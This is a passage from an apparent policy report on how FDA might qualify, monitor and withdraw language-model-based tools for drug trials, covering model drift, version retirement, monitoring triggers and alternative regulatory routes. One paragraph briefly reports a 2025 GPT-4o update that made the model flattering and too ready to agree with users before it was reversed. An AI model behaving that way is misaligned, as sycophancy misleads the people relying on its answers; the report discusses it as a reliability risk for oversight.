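The first two do the most to keep a model to its qualified use. A user can't get treatment advice out of a system that accepts no questions and returns only numbers and quotations that the software has matched against the transcript. Innolitics has advised device makers to restrict inputs and outputs for this reason. It describes a device from UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as one in which the language model holds the conversation but a fixed protocol determines what happens next.

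Narrow inputs and outputs offer little protection against the ADAS-Cog problem. If a sponsor enrolls patients with bipolar disorder, their transcripts and scores will look normal. The software could require staff to enter each patient's age, diagnosis and language, and reject patients who fall outside the context of use. Staff could still enter the wrong diagnosis, but the log would contain a false statement that an inspector could find.

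Access control has a similar gap. A psychiatrist at a trial site, who is an authorized user, might see a patient's score rise and change the patient's medication. That would be patient care, which the context of use excludes, and it could also distort the trial. The sponsor could prevent this by hiding the scores from the sites until the trial ends, provided the sites have another way to notice patients who are getting worse.

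Anyone who keeps logs has to balance inspection against privacy. TORTUS deletes flagged notes within 14 days, which protects patients' privacy. But a drug sponsor has to keep trial records for years, and an inspector would want to trace any score back to its transcript.

Human sign-off is the weakest of the five ways to control scope. Pathologists who reviewed AIM-NASH's scores hardly changed them. Reviewers also judge whether a score is right for the interview, and usually aren't asked whether the tool should be used to score that patient.

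Each limit becomes part of the configured system, so the requestor has to validate the system with all of them switched on. The limits can also interfere with one another. In TORTUS's simulated consultations, the output check reduced drift by less when the input filter was also running.

### Contracts and copies

A contract can prohibit misuse that software can't detect. The owner of Interview Rater could license it only for trials that fit the context of use and require sponsors to report any other trials in which they use it. This would not conflict with the right that Congress gave to "any person", because that right is also limited to the context of use. But the owner would have to find out about a breach and be willing to act against a paying customer.

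Whether a model can be kept to its qualified use also depends on how sponsors get it. If Interview Rater runs on its owner's servers, the owner can enforce the input checks, keep the logs and close an account. If every sponsor has its own copy of an open-weight model, the sponsors' access is secure, but any of them can change the instructions or turn off the log.

A consortium could reduce the problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the qualified version, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. It could also have the software record that code with each score. FDA could then check that the scores in an application came from the unaltered system, but this check would not cover copies that sponsors used for other purposes.

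## What happens when the model changes or the qualification proves wrong?

A sponsor that measures GLDH in 2035 will be measuring the same enzyme that FDA qualified in 2025. Nobody can promise that a language model on its developer's servers will stay the same, because the developer can change it or shut it down. Even if a tool stays the same, new evidence may show that FDA was wrong to qualify it. Congress gave FDA the power to withdraw a qualification, but the agency appears never to have used it.

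### How a hosted model changes

A company that uses a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, usually picks the model by name. A general name, such as "gpt-4", points to whichever release the developer currently prefers, so the company gets new releases without asking for them. A dated name points to one fixed release.

The developer can also change the software around the model. Arnold & Porter lists prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the parts of a generative AI device that may change. If the developer tightened its safety filter, Interview Rater might return fewer scores for patients who talk about suicide, even though the model itself was the same.

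A model's behavior can change through a deliberate update or by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that it had become flattering and too ready to agree with users, and reversed the update within days. In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude gave some users worse answers because of three faults in how the company ran the model, and Anthropic's own tests did not catch the problem. One fault sent requests to wrongly configured servers, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

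A dated model name would not have prevented these faults. Interview Rater runs the model five times and takes the median, which would have helped a little. But the failures were not independent, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same faulty server. If each run had an independent 16% chance of failing, three or more of the five would fail only about 3% of the time.

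### Measurements of drift

The best-known measurement compared two releases of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave both releases the same questions.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84% correct | 51% correct |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| US medical licensing exam questions | 87% correct | 82% correct |

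On the prime numbers, the June release was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. On the coding task, it had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped even correct code from running. The exam scores hardly changed, so a requestor that monitored the model with a general medical exam would have missed both larger changes.

A change in formatting is easy to notice, because Interview Rater's software would reject the output and the second rater would have to score the interview. A change in judgment is harder to notice, because the software would still accept every score if, for example, a new release scored everyone's sleep problems slightly lower.

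Shi and colleagues found drift in a task closer to drug trials, GPT-4's reading of follow-up calls. Specificity fell, then rose above its starting level. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may well vary less. But a sponsor halfway through a trial wouldn't want even the improvement, because it would have measured its early and late patients with different instruments.

### Models retire faster than trials finish

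Developers also shut down old releases, partly because each one ties up computing capacity. These four models show how long a release can last on its developer's own interface:

| Model | Released | Retirement announced | Retired | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | February 2025 | April 2025 | July 2025 | Under 5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | October 2024 | August 2025 | October 2025 | 12 months |
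| o1-mini | September 2024 | April 2025 | October 2025 | 13 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | 22 months |

Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and it gave about two and a half to six months' notice for these four. That is enough time to move a chatbot to a new model, but not to validate a new model for rating depression.

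FDA's targets for reviewing the letter of intent, the plan and the full package add up to 19 months, excluding the requestor's work between them. Three of the four models would have become unavailable before FDA finished, even if the requestor had started the day each model was released and needed no time to collect data. Researchers have tested all three on trial tasks.

### Fixing the version

The simplest protection is to use a dated release and get the developer to promise in writing how long it will stay available. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate this "version pinning" and notice of changes with their model supplier now. A large drug company might get a promise of five years, but a university probably would not.

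Storing the model is safer. The requestor would need to store the parameters (weights), the software that runs them, the numerical precision and the settings for choosing each word, because a change in any of these can alter some outputs. Anyone can keep this archive for an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model could deposit a copy with a trusted third party, which would release it if the developer stopped offering the model, though the developer would be nervous about handing over its most valuable asset.

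Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep running them for customers. Still, preserved weights would let a developer bring an old model back for a few days if an FDA inspector wanted to check a disputed score.

Freezing a model has drawbacks. By 2031, sponsors could still be rating patients with a 2026 model when much better ones are available. Someone also has to keep patching the software around the frozen model against security flaws, and each patch changes that software slightly.

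A frozen model can also become less accurate because the patients change. FDA calls this data drift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developer used. EMA also mentions changes in how doctors understand or classify a disease. Suppose, for example, that the requestor tested Interview Rater on patients taking ordinary antidepressants, and a sponsor then used it in a trial of a psychedelic drug. Some patients might describe vivid changes in perception that the system had never scored. The trial would fit the context of use, which covers drugs for major depressive disorder, but the evidence would not really cover these interviews.

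### Running the same test every night

FDA's device center is considering periodic re-benchmarking, in which the maker would repeat the tests that the device passed before going on sale. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that makers rerun a performance test every night, in case a cloud supplier changes the model without notice.

This works well for a tool with numerical output. For example, a nonprofit could keep 200 interview transcripts and have Interview Rater rescore them every night. If each transcript's total score varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the average is only 2/√200, or 0.14 points, so a shift of half a point in the average would stand out clearly.

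A sponsor could not detect that shift in its own trial data. If it compared 200 patients rated before the change with 200 rated afterward, and scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages would vary by about 1 point by chance alone.

The nonprofit would also have to choose how large a shift should trigger an alarm. With a threshold of half a point, random variation would trigger a false alarm on about one night in 2,000, so a two-year trial would have roughly a 30% chance of at least one. A real half-point shift would trigger the alarm about half the time on any given night, and almost certainly within a week.

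Nightly tests can miss an intermittent fault, such as Claude's in 2025, and they can't detect data drift, because the archived interviews never change. Detecting drift requires someone to review new cases. The device center suggests that independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs. In a drug trial, trained raters could rescore a random sample of recordings without seeing the system's scores.

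### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices have another remedy, the predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. If FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Covington notes that the first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

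Drug law has a similar arrangement for manufacturing. According to FDA's draft guidance on AI, a drug company can propose in its marketing application which features of a model FDA should treat as fixed conditions, and agree in advance on how it will manage changes to them. FDA discusses this mainly for models that help make a drug, explaining that most other uses involve locked data from a model at one point in time. A qualified tool doesn't fit that description well, because many sponsors may use it for a decade or more.

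Section 507 does not mention changes approved in advance. Under FDA's 2020 guidance, the original requestor has to submit a new qualification plan to modify a tool. If a full package follows, FDA's review targets total 16 months, and in practice reviews have taken longer. On that timeline, a requestor that replaced its model every year would replace each one before FDA finished reviewing it.

FDA might avoid this by writing the rules for replacement into the original qualification. For Interview Rater, they could allow a new language model if it met three conditions on interviews that neither developer had seen:

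- Its reliability is no more than 0.05 below that of version 1.0.
- Its average total score is within half a point of version 1.0's.
- Neither result is clearly worse for any age group, sex or regional accent.

Each new version has to be compared with version 1.0, not with the version just before it. If each update were allowed to lower reliability by 0.05, four updates could take it from 0.80 to 0.60, and a trial planned around 0.80 would be too small. The device center's approach avoids this by using the assessment before sale as the baseline.

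The rules should also limit how often the company can try. Suppose a model that is just bad enough that it should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

When EMA qualified AIM-NASH, the liver-biopsy tool, in February 2025, it had no procedure for amending a qualification opinion. In its June 2026 guidance, EMA asks applicants for a plan covering version control, continued validation, responsibilities, and when to contact the regulator. It publishes the agreed plan in the opinion. After a significant change, the holder can submit new results, and EMA can issue an updated opinion and keep the earlier one on its website. EMA decided against fixed intervals for requalification because the methods differ too much.

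### Changes that the supplier makes

A predetermined plan depends on the maker knowing what it will change, and a company that rents its model may not know. In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA's device center asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's foundation model. Covington reports that the center wants feedback on mechanisms including contracts and technical controls. The center took no position in the paper and accepted comments until October 19, 2026.

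According to Arnold & Porter, the center is considering a range of controls for changes generally. The lightest would only require a maker to document a change in its own quality system, while the strictest would require FDA's authorization first. Prior authorization is hard to apply to a supplier's change, since the change may already have happened by the time the maker learns of it.

Lenz points out that device quality rules require a maker to retest a released product when its design changes, but a generative AI product's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger a retest. Lenz adds that the center's ideas for monitoring after sale may require new legal powers.

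If the model changes, the better rule for a qualified drug development tool would be to stop scoring until the new version has been tested. The software can check the model's version before each interview and block scoring if it has changed. A trial can usually wait a few days for a score because the interview is recorded, but a device that advises patients with chest pain can't delay its advice.

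### Which changes should end a qualification

Most changes shouldn't. What matters is whether the evidence still describes the tool, and the following rules would fit both agencies' approaches fairly well.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The same stored model moves to new servers, and scores on archived interviews stay within their normal variation | Record it |
| A security patch, a new version of the speech-to-text program, or a stricter safety filter | Retest before further use, and report the result |
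| A new language model or rewritten instructions | Run the old and new versions side by side, then follow the agreed rules or submit a new qualification plan |
| A new age group, use as a primary endpoint, or removal of the second rater | Seek a separate qualification, and leave the old one in place |
| The developer retires the model and nobody has a copy | Close the tool to new trials |
| New evidence shows that scores are biased or much less reliable than FDA believed | Modify or rescind the qualification |

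Both agencies already treat a new context of use as a new project. EMA's example is a secondary endpoint that a developer wants to make primary.

When a model is retired, the tool becomes unusable, but that gives no reason to doubt the scores the tool already produced. If FDA rescinded the qualification, people might think those scores were wrong. It would be clearer to keep the tool on the list and mark it as no longer available.

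### The power to withdraw a qualification

Section 507(b)(3), which PolicyRisk reproduces, lets FDA rescind or modify a qualification if it determines that the tool is "not appropriate for the proposed context of use". The determination "may be based on new information" that calls the basis for qualification into question. Because Congress wrote "may", FDA could arguably also act after finding a mistake in the original evidence. In its guidance, the agency adds "other regulatory and scientific considerations" as possible grounds.

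FDA's power to modify a qualification may be more useful than its power to rescind one. If Interview Rater proved unreliable for people over 50, FDA could lower the age limit without changing the rest of the qualification.

The committee that qualifies tools would also make this decision, and FDA intends to give a written summary of its reasons. If the requestor asks for a meeting to discuss them, FDA must hold it before the decision takes effect. Congress did not provide for a formal hearing, an appeal within the agency or a transition period, though a requestor could presumably still go to court.

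Sponsors that use the tool have fewer rights than the requestor, even though they may have more to lose. Section 507 does not entitle them to a meeting. FDA plans to notify a sponsor if the decision affects a study in one of the sponsor's applications, and the sponsor should then ask to discuss what to do. A company using the tool in a study that FDA doesn't oversee might not be notified.

FDA also has to publish every rescission and modification on its website, but Congress requires it to update the website only twice a year. A company planning a trial could therefore rely on a withdrawn tool for up to six months. FDA could avoid this by posting each decision on the day it makes it.

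The largest gap is that section 507 doesn't require anyone to look for problems. Medical device manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA, but section 507 doesn't require requestors to report problems, or sponsors to report odd scores they notice. EMA, by contrast, requires any company that submits evidence from a qualified method to justify that the method performed as the published opinion describes, or that changes did no harm. But EMA's guidance contains no procedure for withdrawing an opinion.

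### No withdrawals so far

Neither FDA nor EMA appears ever to have rescinded a qualification, or modified one because its evidence had failed. FDA had qualified eight biomarkers by 2018 and qualified three more in late 2025. Its list in July 2026 had 11, so none has been removed. EMA's clearest revision broadened a qualification. It qualified the stride velocity 95th centile, a measure of walking speed in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, as a secondary endpoint in 2019 and as a primary endpoint in 2023. EMA's *Qualification of novel methodologies for medicine development (QoNM)* lists the kinds of document the agency publishes on these methods, and withdrawal notices are not among them.

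This record could mean that the agencies choose well, since FDA takes years over each tool and keeps the uses narrow, which should make serious errors rare. But sponsors seem to have made little use of most of the tools, so some errors may not have been found.

The nearest precedents are FDA's emergency authorizations in the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency authorized tests for antibodies to the virus on limited evidence in spring 2020, and then revoked two of them:

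| Test | Authorized | Revoked | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chembio DPP COVID-19 IgM/IgG System | April 14, 2020 | June 16, 2020 | More false results than expected, and more than the authorized label stated |
| Autobio Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Rapid Test | April 24, 2020 | August 6, 2020 | Concerns about its accuracy after independent testing |

FDA could act within months because the National Cancer Institute ran many companies' tests on the same panel of about 110 blood samples, and FDA had published minimum figures of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in May 2020. Qualified tools have neither a standing independent laboratory to test them nor a minimum score. The comparison is imperfect because FDA can authorize a product in an emergency if it *may* be effective, and an authorization based on such thin evidence is more likely to need reversing.

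A third revocation resembles data drift. FDA authorized bamlanivimab, an antibody treatment from Eli Lilly, in November 2020 and revoked the authorization for using it alone in April 2021. The drug was the same, but variants of the virus that resisted it had become common.

### A rescission during a trial

Suppose FDA has qualified Interview Rater and three sponsors are using it. One is still enrolling patients, another has submitted a drug application, and the third has an approved drug. Researchers then find that the system does give lower scores to patients who mention a dry mouth, which favors the drug group, so FDA decides to rescind the qualification.

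The trial that is still enrolling can probably survive if trained raters score its recorded interviews. With 246 patients and six interviews each, they would have 1,476 recordings. At 45 minutes each, they could score them all in about 1,100 hours, or roughly a month's work for seven people. The sponsor must decide to do this before anyone sees which patients received the drug, because otherwise it could pick whichever scores looked better.

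But human ratings are noisier. If their reliability is 0.60 instead of 0.80, the trial would have 82 too few patients. A sponsor that kept only the system's scores would be much worse off because it would have no recordings to rescore, so anyone using an AI rater should keep them.

Kidney medicine offers an encouraging example of correcting decisions made with a faulty tool. US hospitals long estimated kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients higher values than other patients with the same blood results, which could delay their placement on the transplant waiting list. In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct these patients' waiting times. This was possible because the old laboratory results were still on file, and within about 15 months hospitals had moved more than 14,000 patients up the list.

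For **the application under review**, the qualification would no longer oblige FDA to accept the scores, and the review division would have to judge them itself. Section 507 does not specify what happens to data collected before a rescission takes effect. Since Interview Rater was qualified only for a secondary endpoint, the drug could still win approval on its primary endpoint, but without a claim based on the faulty scores. If the scores had been the primary endpoint, the sponsor would be left without its main result.

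If FDA rescinded a tool's qualification, a drug approved using that tool would stay on the market for the time being. To revoke the approval, FDA has to use separate legal powers and show, for example, that the drug lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, which can take years. In 2011, FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, based on an early measure of benefit. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019. FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the agency withdrew approval in April 2023.

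A fault that endangers patients calls for a faster response than rescinding the qualification. If a qualified model used to decide who could safely go home after a dose proved faulty, FDA could immediately stop the trials with a clinical hold.

### One faulty model under many qualifications

FDA says it generally doesn't reconsider a qualified tool's suitability, so a mistake in the tool affects every drug program that relies on it. A mistake in a general-purpose model could spread further, because many different tools might run on the same model.

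Suppose ten qualified tools each have a 2% chance per year of a serious fault in their underlying model. If they use ten unrelated models, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is less than one in a thousand. If they all use the same model, and a fault affects every use, there is a 2% chance each year that all ten fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year either way, but FDA would find the second case far harder to manage.

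Drug regulators have seen a failure of this kind. In 2014, French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences, a contractor in Hyderabad, India, that ran trials for many generic drug companies, had manipulated heart tracings. EMA examined more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested there. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 of them. Just over 300 could stay on the market because other data supported them.

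A faulty model probably wouldn't affect every tool built on it equally. The dry-mouth bias that ruins a depression rater wouldn't matter to a system that screens records for a kidney trial. FDA should therefore retest every tool built on the model but rescind qualification only for those that fail.

To do that, FDA has to know which tools use which model. Each tool's technical description would name the model version it uses, so the agency could build a simple index. A confidential master file on the model would also help, because each tool's package would refer to it, but filing one would be voluntary. Sponsors can also reduce the danger by having humans, or a model from another developer, rescore a sample of interviews. They would then have some data to fall back on, as the companies behind those 300 medicines did.

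### Triggers, and who would watch for them

Regulators have already named most of the ingredients of a warning system. In its draft guidance FDA recommends plans for models used in drug manufacturing that specify performance measures, how often to check them, and triggers for retesting. EMA suggested that PathAI set a level of performance below which it would retrain AIM-NASH. Neither agency has published general thresholds, but for Interview Rater they could look like this:

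| Warning sign | Trigger | Response | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's version or digital fingerprint | Any change | Stop scoring and retest | The sponsor, through the software |
| Average score on the archived interviews | Half a point from the baseline, two nights in a row | Hold new scores and investigate | A nonprofit that keeps the archive |
| Agreement with experts on a random sample of new interviews | More than 0.1 below the figure at qualification | Report to FDA, which considers modifying or rescinding | The requestor, with samples from all sponsors |
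| Interviews without a valid score | Twice the rate at qualification | Check for new filters and retest | The sponsor |
| Notice that the developer will retire the model | Any notice | Tell FDA and all sponsors within two weeks | The requestor |
| A serious fault in another tool on the same model | Any report | Retest within 30 days | FDA |

AIM-NASH had to meet the same margin of 0.1 on a similar scale of agreement. One sponsor is unlikely to have enough data to check that margin. If a sponsor had raters rescore 5% of its 1,476 interviews, it would have 74 to compare, and a measured agreement of 0.80 would have an interval of about 0.70–0.87. Five sponsors together would have 370, and the interval would narrow to 0.76–0.83.

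None of these watchers is fully independent. The requestor may earn license fees from the tool, and a sponsor running a trial has little reason to report a fault in the tool that could ruin the trial. Sponsors have also been slow to share results on the qualified kidney markers, even though much less was at stake. The nonprofit is the most independent, but someone would have to fund it for as long as the tool stayed in use.

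FDA could make monitoring more dependable by requiring it as a condition of the context of use. A sponsor that didn't contribute its sample would then be using the tool outside its qualification, and would have to persuade the review division to accept the tool's scores. No one has tested whether section 507 allows such a condition, but FDA already limits how sponsors use a tool, for instance by requiring the standard liver tests alongside GLDH.

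## Would another form of approval suit general-purpose models better?

Qualification lets every drug company rely on a tool after one review, but that review takes years, and few companies want to pay for studies their competitors can use. The delay is a bigger problem for a general-purpose model, because its developer may retire it before the review ends. Four other arrangements are in use or under serious discussion.

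| | Who pays for the evidence | Who may rely on the result | How fast it adapts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | The requestor | Any sponsor, within the context of use | Slowly, because a new model can mean a new plan and package | FDA rescinds it |
| Acceptance in one drug application | The sponsor | That sponsor, for that drug | As fast as the sponsor and its reviewers can agree | With the drug program |
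| Clearance as a medical device | The manufacturer | Users of that product | At once for changes in an agreed plan, otherwise after a new submission | The maker withdraws the product, or FDA acts against it |
| A license like a clinician's (proposed) | The developer, through fees, and the clinic that supervises the AI | The licensed clinic and its patients | At renewal, every one or two years | It expires, or the licensing body revokes it |
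| Duties on the model's developer | The developer | Nobody, for any particular use | The duties apply to each new model | They last as long as the model is on the market |

### One sponsor, one drug

A sponsor that wants to use Interview Rater, the imaginary depression rater, can skip qualification and ask its review division to accept the scores in its own trials. The sponsor pays for the validation itself but can choose the model.

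It can also avoid much of the trouble with retired models. A sponsor that records every interview can score them all with one version after the last patient's last visit. For a trial with 1,476 interviews, running the model five times on each transcript would take 7,380 runs, which a hosted model could probably finish in a day. The human raters would need about another month. The version therefore has to stay available only through the validation and the scoring, which might take less than a year together, whereas a qualified tool has to stay available for every future sponsor. This doesn't work for decisions made during the trial, such as whom to enroll.

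The drawback is that each sponsor has to repeat the validation. Suppose validating a rater for one drug costs $2 million, and a qualification package, which has to satisfy FDA for all sponsors, costs $6 million. Qualification is then cheaper for the industry once a fourth sponsor uses the tool. But four of the first seven clinical outcome assessments that FDA qualified never appeared in a published drug review, so a requestor can't count on four sponsors using its tool. Sponsors that validate separately may also pick different systems, which would make it impossible to compare scores between their drugs.

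For a new model with an uncertain future, acceptance in one application looks like the better first step. Qualification makes more sense later, if several sponsors are using much the same system.

### UpDoc: a language model in front of a dose calculator

FDA's device center has cleared UpDoc, a prescription insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its maker says the app uses language models to communicate with patients. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app tells the patient the next dose.

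The FDA received UpDoc's submission on September 29, 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later (FDA, 2025). UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, in this case d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing.

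According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, a locked algorithm chooses the dose and the language model handles the conversation. If so, that would explain why FDA asked for so little. By default, the dose can change by at most 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

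It is unclear whether FDA thinks it has cleared a generative AI device. UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 as the first for software with patient-facing language models, but in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. The agency may regard the chat as another way of entering data, since FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions "voice or text-based interactions" but not a language model. The announcement may instead have concerned a newer product, a possibility raised in June by Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Innolitics also found no model name, version or settings in the public record, although press reports in 2024 said that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4.

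UpDoc is therefore weak evidence about how FDA would judge a language model. Innolitics points out that the model has to pass on the right facts, so it could still do harm. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the reading moves from inside a typical target range of 80 to 130 to above it, and even a flawless algorithm could then raise the dose. The app can average several readings, so a single error would matter less than repeated errors.

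FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan that lets UpDoc add new insulin products, new ways of entering data, and languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, if each change passes every test and leaves the dosing logic deterministic. If UpDoc made a significant change outside the plan without a new submission, the device would be "adulterated" and "misbranded", in violation of federal law. Section 507 has no comparable penalty for a requestor that changes a qualified tool.

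Adding a language is a small change for a dose calculator but a large one for a language model, so the plan shows that UpDoc's clearance rests entirely on the calculator. Interview Rater couldn't use the same design because no fixed rule turns a conversation into a depression score, and the model's reading of the interview is itself the measurement. A system for screening patients could use it more easily, with a model pulling facts from the records and ordinary code applying the entry criteria.

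Clearance would also not address what a drug sponsor needs to establish, because it concerns whether a product is safe and effective for the patients who use it. The sponsor would still have to persuade its review division that the product's output showed something about a drug.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Device rules suit a narrow tool from one manufacturer. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that a generative product may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, with nobody clearly accountable. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) proposed licensing such systems instead.

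In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a fuller version in JAMA, for clinical AI that works without supervision. Bergman explains it in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, using a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

1. The AI takes all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It has to do at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
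2. It works in the clinic under supervision, like a resident, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It gets a license for certain tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The license lasts one or two years, with monitoring throughout, and the AI has to earn renewal.

To run this, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the health department, pay for it with developers' fees, and make its decisions binding on the states.

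Patel and Blumenthal, whose proposal also follows clinical training, leave more undecided. According to Craven, they call it an oversight mechanism and "not a regulatory scheme", and suggest that either FDA or a new public-private board could certify and decertify AI tools. Pearson's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* describes a third division of labor, proposed by Julia Hinckley of Penn, in which FDA would assess tools before use, state medical boards would oversee them afterward, and a federal board would coordinate. A model state bill, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would guarantee a final decision within 90 days of a complete application and require a two-thirds vote of the licensing board for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The voting requirement is a strange safeguard, since it makes a license harder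 to narrow than to widen.

The legal basis for this approach is uncertain. In the United States, states license doctors and FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, a question that FDA left open in its discussion paper. Utah already lets a company called Doctronic use AI to prescribe some drugs, on the theory that prescribing is part of medical practice and so a matter for the states. Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* notes that Congress is considering a bill to permit AI prescribing with state approval, which suggests that current law may not allow it.

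A license for specific tasks in a specific place is closer to a qualified context of use than the comparison with doctors suggests, but it would fit drug trials badly. A depression trial might have 60 sites. If each had to review 50 interviews before its license began, clinicians would review 3,000, about twice as many as the whole trial contains. Scoring every interview at one center would avoid this.

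The expiry date is the part of licensing worth adopting. A license lapses unless someone shows that the product still works, whereas a qualification lasts until FDA acts. EMA rejected fixed intervals because its methods vary, which is a good reason for a blood marker but a weaker one for a tool that depends on a hosted language model. FDA could qualify such tools for, say, three years, with an exception for trials already under way. Section 507 doesn't provide for expiry, so Congress might have to add it.

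### Duties on the developer, whatever the use

The European Union's AI Act places some duties on the company that makes a general-purpose model, before anyone has chosen a use. Since August 2025, a developer that puts a new model on the EU market has had to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give the companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
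- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Developers of models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. Open-weight models are mostly exempt from the first two duties. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

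These duties fall on the company that has the information, whereas qualification can't bind that company if the requestor only rents the model. FDA's device center has suggested a voluntary master file for such information, and the EU requires developers to share some of it. Under that rule, the company behind Interview Rater would learn what its supplier knew about the model's limits. But the Act doesn't require a developer to keep an old version running, which is what a sponsor in the middle of a trial needs most.

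A sponsor also could not cite a developer's compliance as evidence that a model rates depression well. Bergman makes this point about an American plan for voluntary review of the most powerful models before release. The review covers the model, but "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The EU regulates uses separately, through its rules for high-risk AI systems, and it exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, an exemption that may cover some trial tools. Developer duties would make a qualification package easier to write but would not replace it.

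### How aviation qualifies its tools

Engineers who write aircraft software also qualify tools, but each qualification covers only the tool's role in one project. They follow DO-330, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011.

Under the rules for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or shortens a required step and nobody separately verifies its output. How much evidence the team needs depends on what the tool does and what would happen if the aircraft software failed. The requirements range from level 1, the most demanding, to level 5, the least.

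| What the tool does | If failure could be catastrophic | If failure would be minor |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that goes into the aircraft, and so could add an error | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies skipping some other step | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Checks the software, and so could miss an error | Level 5 | Level 5 |

At level 5 the team mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs, on the project's own computers. The higher levels also require evidence of how the tool's makers specified, built and checked it. A language model could plausibly reach level 5 for a narrow job, but it couldn't realistically reach level 1, because nobody can trace its billions of parameters to written requirements. A team could still use the model to write flight code if they verified that code as thoroughly as they would a person's.

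FDA's idea of model risk is much the same, but aviation is stricter about human checks, and a tool still needs to be qualified if a person only glances at its output. By that standard, the pathologists who accept nearly all of AIM-NASH's scores probably wouldn't count as verifying them.

The company seeking approval for the aircraft pays to qualify the tool, although toolmakers sell "qualification kits" of documents and test cases, and each customer runs the tests itself. The tool's approval ends with the project, but a later project can reuse the evidence if the tool, its surroundings and its role haven't changed.

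A kit would be a good compromise between acceptance in one application and full qualification. It could contain pass marks and a shared set of scored interviews, and each sponsor would test its chosen model on those interviews. Toolmakers can give their kits to customers, but a neutral body would have to keep this one, at least for hosted models, so that developers couldn't train on the interviews.

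### What the comments asked for

Patients, health care providers, medical technology firms and others sent FDA's device center more than 500 comments on its August 2026 paper about generative AI. The comments concern devices, but the dispute over who should carry the burden would also arise for drug tools.

Business groups mostly want to limit the consequences of a high risk rating. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts the center's risk grid as a guide to evidence but not as a new way of classifying devices. It warns that if a slightly higher rating brought much heavier requirements, companies would design products around the boundaries. It also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It prefers tests of specific tasks to tests of "competency", and wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests. The Chamber's members have different interests when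 a model changes, because device makers would like the old version to stay available and model developers would like to switch it off.

Providers want the companies to be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups consider the makers best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in Owens's experience they don't always do so.

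Qualification does poorly on the providers' test. A drug sponsor is responsible for its trial data even if it has never examined the model's internals, while the requestor, who knows more about the model, has no continuing duty under section 507. Monitoring requirements in the context of use would bind only the sponsors.

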